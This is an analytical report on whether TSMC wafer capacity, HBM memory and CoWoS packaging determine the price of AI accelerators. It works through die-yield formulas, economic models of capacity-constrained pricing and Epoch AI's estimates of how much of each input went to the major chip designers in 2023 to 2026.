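# Do Wafer Supply and Fabrication Capacity Set the Price of AI Accelerators?

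## What goes into an AI accelerator, and what exactly is the claim?

An AI accelerator is a chip package that runs AI models by doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions, many of them at once. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known examples. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips in total by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those units and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use.

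Most companies that design accelerators have them made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms. These companies therefore compete for the same production lines. They also compete for memory from the same three suppliers. Some analysts think this shared manufacturing capacity sets the price and availability of accelerators, whichever design a buyer picks. Others think design, software and bargaining power matter at least as much.

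### Design

Accelerators fall into two groups according to who can buy them. In this report, a GPU (the name comes from "graphics processing unit") means a general-purpose accelerator on sale to any customer, chiefly from Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD. A custom chip is one that a large user designs or commissions for itself, as Google does with the TPU and Amazon with Trainium. This distinction has weakened somewhat. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes part of the 2026 growth in TPU shipments to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

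Google has long worked with the American chip company Broadcom on the TPU, and Amazon's design unit, Annapurna Labs, has support from Marvell and Alchip on Trainium. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon also rely on outside partners for manufacturing and packaging, which is why finished but unshipped chips do not appear on their balance sheets. A custom chip therefore lets its buyer avoid Nvidia, but the buyer still depends on TSMC and usually on an intermediary.

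### Wafer processing

TSMC builds the chips on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across that each carry many copies of the same circuit. Lithography machines print the pattern layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Manufacturers measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a month.

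A node is a generation of the manufacturing process. TSMC labels its recent ones N5, N3 and N2, with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more transistors into the same area. In 2025 the leading accelerators used two node families. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell used 4N and 4NP, which are variants of N5, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 also used 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 used 3 nm. Newer designs are converging on N3. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 move to it, Google's TPU v8 stays on it, and AMD keeps it for part of the MI400 but moves the compute dies to N2. Chiam and colleagues base much of their case on this convergence, because it puts designs that used to be made on separate production lines onto the same one.

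TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes older nodes, so it understates how much accelerators depend on TSMC. Epoch AI uses a share of about 90% for advanced nodes. However, Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, notes that Samsung has won orders for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, an accelerator, and has a $16.5 billion long-term agreement with Tesla.

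### Cutting, testing and yield

A die is one piece of patterned silicon from the wafer. Once processing ends, test equipment probes the dies to find the faulty ones, and a saw or laser then cuts the wafer into individual dies. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

How many dies fit on a wafer follows from geometry. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) gives a standard estimate:

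$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{\pi (D/2)^2}{A} - \frac{\pi D}{\sqrt{2A}} \right\rfloor$$

Here D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge would cut off, and the brackets round the result down to a whole number. For a very large die of 800 mm² on a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 88.4 and the second is 23.6, which leaves 64 dies. If each accelerator uses two dies, a wafer with no defects would supply 32 accelerators.

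No wafer is perfect. The usual model of die yield, which the same paper shares with *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips assembled from several dies, is

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{dA}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

where d is the number of defects per square centimetre, A is now in square centimetres, and α describes how far the defects cluster together. Suppose d is 0.05 and α is 3. These are assumptions for the sake of the example, since TSMC does not disclose the yields of particular accelerators. The yield is then 69%, which means about 44 good dies and 22 accelerators. Double the defect density and the yield drops to 49%, enough for only 15 accelerators. Epoch AI takes 50–85% as typical of advanced nodes, a range that corresponds to between 16 and 27 accelerators from this wafer.

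The same two equations show that a designer can get more working silicon from a wafer by making the dies smaller. If the die is halved to 400 mm², 143 fit instead of 64, which is more than double because smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge. Yield also rises to 82% at the assumed defect density, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Together, these changes give about a third more working silicon per wafer. However, an accelerator of the same size now needs four dies rather than two, and they have to be joined. *Chiplet Actuary* warns that multiplying the yields at each stage, which works for a single-die chip, gives the wrong answer for these assemblies.

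### Memory, packaging and the server

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it. The amount per accelerator has grown fast, from 141 GB in Nvidia's H200 to 288 GB in its B300.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory using a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes as a thin silicon layer of dense, short wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them into the space. CoWoS is also done on 300 mm wafers, so its capacity is also measured in "wafers per month" and is easy to confuse with logic capacity. A failed package also wastes the good die and memory inside it. Epoch AI estimates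 yields of 95–99% for the mature version of the process and somewhat less for the newer version that Blackwell needs. At a 95% yield, the 22 accelerators in the worked example become 21.

Other firms can do some of this work. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports CoWoS orders spilling over to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor, and to Intel, which has a rival process called EMIB.

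The steps also happen at different times. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before, with the HBM in hand by then. These are rough industry averages, and they depend on the starting point. The methodology behind Epoch AI's component data counts from the finished wafer and uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14. With the 16-week lead time, extra wafers in January become extra accelerators in about May, if memory and a packaging slot are available.

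Server makers do the last step, fitting the accelerators into servers and racks with thousands of cheaper parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro among the brands, and Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn among the firms that build for other companies' brands. It finds this part of the chain much harder to trace than the rest, with plants in Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico.

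Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure market concentration at several of these steps. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the table below, the share for advanced wafer processing comes from Epoch AI, and the other figures come from Akimitsu.

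| Step | Main firms | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | three suppliers | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | about 86% (one firm) | – |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced wafer processing | TSMC | about 90% | – |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
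| CoWoS-type packaging | TSMC | about 90% | 8,100 |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta and others | – | – |

Nvidia's 86% share of accelerator design seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's finding that it shipped only about half of all units. The higher figure probably measures sales, and the TPUs that Google keeps for its own data centres would add little to those. Either way, the table does not settle the dispute over prices. TSMC dominates fabrication and Nvidia dominates design to a similar degree, so market shares alone cannot show which of them is responsible for what buyers pay.

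Akimitsu cautions that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of a product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up a tenth of the cost of an accelerator and its price doubles, the accelerator costs about 10% more to make. If the input is unavailable, no accelerators can be made. Akimitsu makes this argument chiefly about minerals such as gallium, but it also applies to foundries. The capacity view therefore has to rest mainly on how many accelerators the factories can make, and much less on what TSMC charges for a wafer.

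### Four prices under one name

"The price of an accelerator" can mean at least four things, and they do not always move together.

The contract price is what a buyer pays the designer, or the design partner, for one packaged chip. Companies report revenue by business segment, not by chip, so analysts estimate this price. Release prices give a rough idea. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's P100 at $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 at $34,000 in 2022. Google doesn't sell the TPUs it puts in its own data centres, so they have no sale price, only what Google pays Broadcom and its other suppliers.

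A server or rack price covers much more than the accelerator. Epoch AI's chip-level costs exclude host processors, network switches, storage, cooling and power delivery, but a rack buyer pays for many of these. The rack price also includes ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues count 1,536 GB of it per host processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks, up from 512 GB in the previous generation. A rise in the price of this memory can therefore make a rack more expensive even if the GPU's price doesn't change.

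Most users rent accelerators rather than buy them, and pay in dollars per GPU-hour. Cloud companies publish hourly rates, but Carpinelli and colleagues point out that large customers often negotiate contracts with a minimum spend and undisclosed terms. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* therefore combines quotes from clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices. Rents follow the demand for existing chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose 40% in 2026, four years after the chip's release, although the cost of making those H100s had not changed.

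The last measure is the price per unit of computing, which is the amount paid divided by the computation it buys. The H100 cost about six times as much as the P100 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 94%. Epoch AI regards this measure as the one that matters to buyers.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the capacity claim is that the choice of design has no effect on prices. Every serious accelerator needs advanced wafers, HBM and advanced packaging from much the same few suppliers, so on this view a buyer who switches from a GPU to a TPU still pays a price set by the same limited capacity. The weak form is that capacity sets the general level of prices and design shifts it at the margin. This is more plausible but harder to test, because a shift of 5% and a shift of 40% could both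 count as marginal, and it tells a buyer little until someone estimates the size of the shift.

The claim's plausibility also depends on which price it is about. The strong form is most plausible as an explanation of the general scarcity of accelerators, and least plausible for the price per unit of computing. Two chips that use the same amount of silicon can do different amounts of work, so a design that gets more computing from each wafer increases the supply of computing even if TSMC produces no more wafers.

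Chiam and colleagues make the fullest case for capacity's role. They call TSMC the "kingmaker" among customers competing for N3 wafers and argue that cloud companies would spend more if more silicon were available. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources thought TSMC used its October earnings call to assert more openly the bargaining power it gets from its technical lead and scale. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) similarly lists constraints on the supply of advanced processes among the reasons for the industry's record revenue.

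Yet Chiam and colleagues' own arithmetic shows that the number of accelerators depends on their design as well as on the number of wafers. They calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 2026 smartphone wafers on N3 to accelerators, about 109,000 wafers, it could make either 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, given enough memory and packaging. That is roughly 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. Both figures are well below the 22 in the worked example, probably in part because the host processors and network chips that accompany each accelerator also use N3 wafers. The comparison does not show which design uses a wafer better, because a Rubin and a TPU v7 do not provide equal amounts of computing.

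The long-run evidence for design is Epoch AI's seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar, although the same overview calls TSMC and the memory makers chokepoints. SemiAnalysis, whose analysts also make the capacity case, reports that Blackwell chips generate up to 30 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier, with similar improvements for TPU v7 and Trainium3. Neither figure isolates the effect of design, because the Blackwell comparison includes a year of software improvements and Epoch AI attributes the long-run gain to better chip architecture, arithmetic with fewer digits, and the foundry's denser transistors.

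## How can a manufacturing shortage set a price?

An accelerator needs its inputs in nearly fixed amounts. A package designed around eight stacks of HBM cannot ship with six, and spare memory does nothing to replace a missing processor die. Economists call this a fixed-proportions, or Leontief, technology. Output is the smallest of the amounts that the separate inputs would allow:

$$Q = \min(30W,\; M,\; K)$$

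Here W is the number of wafers, M is the number of accelerators for which there is enough memory, and K is the number of packaging slots. The 30 is the assumed number of working accelerators per wafer, a round figure somewhat higher than the 21 from the yield calculation above.

If a manufacturer has 50 wafers that each yield 30 accelerators, memory for 2,000 accelerators and packaging for 1,800, it can make 1,500. More memory would not raise output, because wafers are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output. Ten more wafers would raise output to 1,800, but any beyond that would add nothing because packaging would then be the binding constraint. Buyers would see much the same shortage whether wafers or packaging limited output.

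These proportions are fixed only for a given design. A designer can change the amount of memory or the size of the dies over a few years, but not for packages due this spring.

### From a fixed output to a price

Suppose demand follows P = 200 − 0.05Q, where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q is the number of accelerators sold. The buyer willing to pay the most would pay almost $200,000 for an accelerator, and every further 100 units lower the price by $5,000. Making an accelerator costs $10,000. There are still 50 wafers, and from here on memory and packaging are plentiful. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

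At a price of $60,000, buyers would want 2,800 accelerators, but sellers can make only 1,500, so 1,300 orders would go unfilled. Sellers can therefore raise the price to $125,000, where demand falls to 1,500. If the production cost doubled to $20,000 per accelerator, the price would still be $125,000. If every buyer became willing to pay $20,000 more, the price would rise by $20,000 and output would stay the same.

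Comin and Johnson (2026), in *Perspectives on Supply Chains and Inflation*, describe the same situation for a whole economy, writing that supply is "essentially vertical" once capacity constraints bind. Real industries reach that limit gradually. In *Convex Supply Curves*, Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar found that supply curves are nearly flat when factories have plenty of slack and get steeper as they approach full capacity. After a change in demand, industries with slack expanded production twice as much as industries close to their limit.

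### Scarcity rent and the value of one more wafer

In the example, price exceeds cost by $115,000 per accelerator, or $172.5 million across all 1,500. This is scarcity rent, income above cost that exists because supply cannot expand.

A fixed supply isn't enough to produce a scarcity rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation and scarce resources, shows that a physically fixed stock of computing hardware need not earn a permanent rent, because the limit on throughput also has to bind. If there were exactly 130 wafers and no more could be made, competing sellers would still earn no rent, because 130 wafers are enough to make more accelerators than buyers want at $10,000. TSMC's dominance in advanced wafers therefore doesn't prove that there is a scarcity rent, since the wafers must also be in short supply.

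The rent can also be calculated per wafer. *Linear Optimization and Duality* (Tovey, 2020) defines the shadow price of a limited resource as the value of one more unit to its user, which is also the most the user would pay for it. With one more wafer, a small designer can make 30 more accelerators and earn $115,000 above cost on each, so it gains $3.45 million. Memory has a shadow price of zero here because there is already more than enough of it.

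A shadow price is already net of the costs that went into the calculation. If the $10,000 cost of an accelerator includes the usual price of its share of a wafer, the $3.45 million is therefore the most that the designer could pay above the wafer's usual price, not the most it should pay in total. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, a note for managers, warns against confusing the two.

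A firm that sold every accelerator on the market would value the same wafer at only about $1.2 million, because the 30 extra units would lower the price by $1,500. The firm would lose that amount on each of the 1,500 accelerators it was already selling, or $2.25 million in total.

### When the number of sellers stops mattering

Since $1.2 million is still a gain, the sole seller uses all 50 wafers and charges $125,000, exactly as a crowd of competing sellers would. To see how far this goes, take the sole seller's profit in thousands of dollars:

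$$(200 - 0.05Q - 10)\,Q$$

The sole seller's profit is largest when Q is 1,900, which takes about 63 wafers and gives a price of $105,000. If the seller had 100 wafers, it would still make only 1,900 accelerators and leave about 37 wafers unused. Many price-taking sellers (sellers too small to affect the price) would use all 100 wafers to make 3,000 accelerators and sell them at $50,000 each. With more than about 127 wafers, the competitive price would equal the $10,000 cost per accelerator, and capacity would no longer affect it.

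So capacity alone sets the price only when it is below the amount a sole seller would choose to use, which is about 63 wafers in this example. Above that amount, the number of sellers also affects the price.

In the Bertrand model, two firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals cost, just as it would with many sellers. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that this result requires firms to produce after they learn what demand is. In their model, two identical firms build capacity, see how much the other has built, and then set their prices. If both capacities are small, each firm charges the price at which the two together just sell out. Neither gains by cutting its price, because it has nothing more to sell, or by raising it, because the lost sales would cost more than the extra margin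 would bring in.

With these numbers and an equal split of the wafers, that holds up to about 84 wafers. Beyond that, no single price is stable. Each firm gains by raising its price above the sell-out level, but once both have done so, each gains by undercutting the other. In the model's solution, both firms therefore pick their prices at random from a range. The table shows prices in thousands of dollars.

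| Wafers available | One seller | Two equal sellers | Many price-taking sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 75 | 105 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 100 | 105 | 54–67.5 | 50 |
| 130 | 105 | 32–56 | 10 |

Kreps and Scheinkman also model how much capacity the two firms would build. If the highest price any buyer would pay is a and the unit cost is b, the final price is (a + 2b)/3, the same as in an older model by Antoine Augustin Cournot in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Here the price is about $73,000 and capacity is about 84 wafers. Capacity is this low because only two firms decided how much to build, although it seems to set the price at the moment of sale, when both firms sell all they can make. A shortage this year can therefore result from market power at the time of investment.

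The paper says that its model is not meant as an accurate picture of any important duopoly, and that real competition has more than two stages. The result also depends on who gets the lower-priced firm's limited output. The paper assumes that this output goes to the customers who value it most, and calls the choice of rule "not innocuous". A chip designer that favoured its oldest customers during a shortage would break that rule.

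The condition also holds when products differ, as accelerators do. *Mergers of capacity-constrained firms* (Greenfield and Sandford, 2018), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, considers a merger of two firms with similar but distinct products. If each firm can make only 4 units, the price is 12 both before and after the merger. If each can make 6, the merger raises the price from 8 to 10, because the merged firm prefers to sell 5 of each product and leave some capacity idle. If both have plenty of capacity, the merger raises the price by half, from 6.67 to 10. A merger of two constrained firms raises prices only if at least one of the capacity constraints stops binding afterwards.

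Some evidence for this pattern comes from North American aluminium producers, whose costs rise steeply near full capacity. Bresnahan and Suslow (1989), in *Oligopoly Pricing with Capacity Constraints*, found that when capacity was binding, prices were high over a broad range of industry concentration. Concentration made more difference at the bottom of the business cycle, when smelters had spare capacity. Similarly, in laboratory markets with two or three sellers, Normann and Fonseca found in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* that more capacity led to lower prices for a given number of sellers.

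The 63-wafer threshold depends on demand. If the most any buyer would pay rose from $200,000 to $300,000 and the demand curve kept the same slope, the sole seller would want to make 2,900 accelerators, which would take about 97 wafers. A seller with 75 wafers, who previously left some unused, would now use them all. A change in demand can therefore make the capacity view true or false even if TSMC doesn't add or close any production lines.

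A price rise during a shortage is therefore hard to interpret. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on financial contracts for computing, states the rival view that Nvidia's own pricing decisions largely determine prices because it dominates the market. The same paper reports that H100 prices rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the shortage of 2023. But a designer short of wafers would have raised its price whether it dominated the market or was one of a hundred small designers.

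### How design still matters

Suppose half of the 50 wafers go to a new design that gets 20% more useful computing out of each wafer. If one unit is the computing power of an original accelerator, the 25 wafers of the old design supply 750 units and the 25 of the new design supply 900, for a total of 1,650. The price per unit falls from $125,000 to $117,500. Five extra wafers of the old design would have had the same effect.

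The price of a package can rise even as the price of computing falls. If the better design also yields 30 packages per wafer, each package does the work of 1.2 old accelerators and sells for $141,000. A buyer who compared only package prices would miss that computing had become 6% cheaper.

The better design also earns more per wafer. If a unit of computing sells for $117,500 and costs $10,000, an ordinary wafer brings in $3.23 million above cost and a wafer of the better design brings in $3.87 million. If the foundry charges both designers the same, the better designer can keep the difference of about $645,000. Part of a leading designer's profit may therefore come from better design, even when wafers are short.

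A large enough design improvement would end the shortage. If all 50 wafers went to a design with 27% more computing per wafer, output would reach 1,900 units, the most a sole seller would choose to produce. Any further gain would leave wafers idle unless rivals used them. The strong form of the capacity claim therefore holds only if competing designs get about the same computing from a wafer, and whether actual chips do is an empirical question.

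Design can affect demand as well as supply. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) attributes the high profits on AI chips to switching costs and software ecosystems as well as to manufacturing constraints. If a customer's software runs well only on Nvidia's GPUs, spare TPUs are a poor substitute, and the division of wafers between designers begins to affect prices. In an example from Greenfield and Sandford, buyers like two products equally, but one firm can make up to 8 units and the other only 4.5. The first firm's product sells for 7.3 and the second's for 9.1. A shared foundry removes such price gaps only if it can shift wafers towards the scarcer product.

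### Who collects the rent

The $115,000 of rent on each accelerator could go to any of several companies in the supply chain. If the foundry charges only its usual wafer price, the designer can sell at $125,000 and keep all the rent. If the foundry raises its price by $900,000 per wafer, each accelerator costs $30,000 more to make, and the designer's margin drops to $85,000. The designer can't pass the increase on, because at any price above $125,000 some of the 1,500 accelerators would go unsold.

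A memory maker or cloud provider with enough bargaining power could take a share in the same way. Suppose the designer sells to cloud companies at $70,000, perhaps to keep their goodwill. The cloud companies still have only 1,500 accelerators to rent out, so they can charge rents that correspond to a price of $125,000 and keep the $55,000 difference. The lower contract price doesn't reduce what the final user pays.

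*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* makes a similar distinction. Its model describes demand, but showing who receives the rent requires a separate account of who owns the scarce resource. Market shares suggest who those owners might be. To the concentrated steps already described, Akimitsu adds chip-manufacturing equipment, where five makers have 70% of the market, and blank silicon wafers, where five have 90%.

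The split leaves the final price unchanged only while output stays fixed, and a sole designer will cut output if the foundry raises its price too far. Suppose the foundry raised its price by $1.5 million per wafer instead of $900,000. Each accelerator would then cost $60,000 to make. Competing designers would still buy all 50 wafers, but a sole designer would earn more by cutting output to 1,400 accelerators and charging $130,000 each. The most the foundry could add without causing such a cut is $1.2 million per wafer, the sole seller's shadow price from earlier. To take more, it would need a different kind of contract, such as a fixed fee or a commitment from the designer to buy a set number of wafers.

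The split also affects later supply, because a company that collects the rent has more money to invest. But if its income depends on the shortage, the company may not want to end it.

### Observations that would separate the two views

A high profit margin can't show which view is right, since we would expect one under either. Economists faced the same difficulty with California's wholesale electricity prices, which in the summer of 2000 were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. Power companies could point to a real scarcity of generating capacity, but critics suspected them of exploiting it.

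*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) compares actual power prices with an estimate of the competitive price, which is what power would have sold for if every plant had run whenever the price exceeded its own running cost. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. The paper attributes 21% of the increase to higher production costs, 20% to rents that competitive sellers would have earned anyway, and 59% to market power. The same subtraction works in the example. When a sole seller has 100 wafers and charges $105,000, the cost is $10,000, scarcity accounts for another $40,000, and market power accounts for the remaining $55,000. When the seller has 50 wafers, scarcity accounts for the whole margin over cost.

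The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of costs. Brennan (2003), in *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power*, objected that researchers who relied on average variable costs were sure to find "market power" in California whether or not it existed. Borenstein and colleagues had detailed technical records of each plant from when the industry was regulated, but analysts of accelerators have nothing as good. A brief shortage is also harder for a seller to exploit in chips than in electricity, because a cloud company can stockpile chips for a few months, while electricity is almost impossible to store.

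Unused capacity is more direct evidence. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, accept that prices can exceed marginal cost in a perfectly competitive market when capacity is short, so they checked whether power plants that could have run at a profit stood idle when prices were high. Many produced much less than they could have. The one supplier with no significant sign of holding back had apparently sold most of its output in advance, so it had nothing to gain from a higher price on the day.

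For accelerators, the equivalent would be a designer that turned down wafers it could have had, or kept finished chips off the market, while prices were well above cost. Idle capacity at a single step would not count, because wafers may be waiting for memory or packaging. Full order books are weak evidence that a shortage is setting the price. As *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out, customers may place duplicate orders during a shortage, which disappear when supply recovers.

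Margins are more informative about competition once supply increases. If the number of wafers doubles from 50 to 100, profit per accelerator falls from $115,000 to $40,000 with competing sellers, but only to $95,000 with a sole seller. The difference is much less obvious in gross margin, the figure companies usually report, which falls from 92% to 80% with competing sellers and to about 90% with a sole seller.

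An analyst also needs to check that supply caused the change. *Supply Chain Constraints and Inflation* (Comin, Johnson and Jones, 2023) uses prices and quantities together to work out why capacity constraints were binding in the American economy. An increase in demand raises both prices and output, while a loss of capacity raises prices and lowers output. If accelerator prices fall while shipments grow, supply has probably eased. If prices and shipments fall together, weaker demand is the more likely cause, and a small fall in margins would then be weak evidence about market power.

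The contrast is clearest when new rivals use the same factories as the incumbent. With 50 wafers, a new designer can only take wafers from the incumbent, so the price stays at $125,000 unless the newcomer gets more computing out of each wafer. With 100 wafers, a second seller with half of them would lower the price from $105,000 to between $54,000 and $67,500. A rival that had its chips made elsewhere, for example at Samsung, would add both wafers and competition, so prices could fall whether a wafer shortage or a lack of competition had kept them high.

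## Which input has been short, and when?

Packaging and HBM limited accelerator production in 2023, when TSMC had processor wafers to spare. Packaging stayed short until early 2025, and memory became the tighter input over the rest of that year. By March 2026 N3 wafers were short as well, and since about July packaging has been tight again.

| Period | Processor wafers | HBM | CoWoS packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
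| Mid-2023 | Spare capacity on N5 | Short | Short |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Available | Limited | Short |
| Rest of 2025 | Mostly available, tight by year-end | Very short by year-end | Easing, except for Blackwell's version |
| Early 2026 | N3 short | Short | Easing |
| From mid-2026 | N3 and N2 short | Short | Short |

Sales and capacity data cover 2024 and 2025 fairly well. The evidence for 2026 is thinner and consists of one research firm's forecast, remarks by TSMC's management, and reports in the trade press.

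### 2023: wafers in storage

Buyers who ordered an H100 in July 2023 could not expect delivery until 2024, but a shortage of processor dies was not the cause. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* that weak demand for PCs, smartphones and ordinary servers had left TSMC using less than 70% of its N5 capacity. Nvidia ordered large numbers of H100 wafers well before anyone could package them. TSMC almost finished processing these wafers, then stored them in a "die bank". Nvidia got slightly better terms for committing to buy the finished product.

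Partly finished goods pile up just before a bottleneck, so the die bank is strong evidence that wafers were not the binding constraint. Any extra wafers would also have gone into storage.

HBM and CoWoS had no such slack. PC and phone makers had left N5 capacity that Nvidia could take over, but they had never used much HBM or CoWoS. AI chips already made up most of the demand for both and, by Patel and colleagues' estimate, had absorbed all the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023. SK Hynix made over 95% of HBM3, the type in most H100s, while Samsung expected to start shipping it later that year and Micron was still on the previous generation. Even so, Patel and colleagues called CoWoS the real bottleneck. TSMC had probably not expected the surge to come so fast. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said at the time that a customer had phoned in the previous two days to ask for a big increase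 in packaging.

So the price of an H100 rose in 2023 while the wafers used to make it were plentiful and slightly cheap for Nvidia. Manufacturing capacity can explain the increase only if "capacity" includes packaging and memory.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt to locate the bottleneck, estimating how much of the world's 2025 supply of three inputs went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The four companies used over 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (those made on 3–5 nm processes). Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on accelerator production that year.

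| Input | Estimated world supply for 2025's accelerators | Basis of the estimate | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | TSMC's revenue | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | memory makers' sales | over 90% |
| CoWoS | 580,000–625,000 wafers | reported capacity | over 90% |

Companies publish none of these quantities directly. TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each node, so Epoch AI divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, N3 revenue of $8.01 billion at $20,000 a wafer implies about 400,000 wafers. Dividing by TSMC's 90% share of advanced capacity gives roughly 445,000 worldwide. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's N3 shipments in the same quarter at 385,000, fairly close to the 400,000 estimate.

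Epoch AI bases its memory estimate on Micron's statement that the HBM market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses industry analysts' year-end figures of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000–75,000 for 2025, and assumes steady growth in between.

Because of production lags, accelerators shipped in 2025 used logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and memory and packaging from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. This is why the HBM figure in the table is below the $35 billion for the calendar year.

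To estimate demand, Epoch AI infers the number of accelerators from company revenue, adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and converts the total into the inputs needed to make them. For logic, it divides the total by the number of working accelerators per wafer. At 21 per wafer, the figure from the earlier yield calculation, a million accelerators would need about 48,000 wafers.

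Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. Each uncertain quantity, such as a yield or a wafer price, gets a triangular distribution defined by its lowest plausible, most likely, and highest plausible values. The simulation draws a value for each quantity independently, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. The published estimate is the median of the results, with a range that contains 90% of them. If the real errors are correlated, for example because analysts overestimate the yields of all large chips, the true uncertainty is wider than the published range.

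Epoch AI lists further weaknesses. The number of accelerators depends on assumed prices and product mix, die sizes and yields are estimates, and the split of Nvidia's inventory between GPUs and other products is a guess. The method also leaves out any stock held for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use.

A fuller quarterly dataset from Epoch AI gives the four designers somewhat different shares for 2025, at about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic. Both versions imply that the designers used roughly 400,000 logic wafers. The logic share differs mainly because the estimates of world supply differ, with the quarterly data putting it at about 3.8 million wafers.

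Outside estimates for individual companies are mostly close to those in the dataset. JP Morgan puts AMD's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, against 55,000 in the dataset, and TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, against 69%. The largest disagreement is over Google's TPU, for which Epoch AI estimates 81,000 CoWoS wafers and JP Morgan 96,000. But JP Morgan counts everything that goes through Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers.

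### Was logic really plentiful?

I find the numbers more convincing than the inference from them. A designer's share of an input does not measure how scarce the input is. Hardly anyone except accelerator designers buys HBM, so the four largest designers would take most of it even in a glut. And a designer with a small share of a fully booked production line may be unable to get more wafers.

Epoch AI's supply estimates add to the difficulty. Those for logic and HBM are based on sales, which would not show idle production lines. Of the three inputs, only CoWoS has a supply figure based on capacity.

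The shares measure how much of an input other users could give up. To make 50% more accelerators, the four designers would need another 6% of the world's advanced logic wafers. Other users have 88%, so they would have to give up about a fifteenth of their wafers. The same increase would take another 45% of the world's packaging capacity, and other users have 10% or less. More packaging therefore has to come from new capacity, while TSMC could supply more logic wafers by favouring accelerators over phones.

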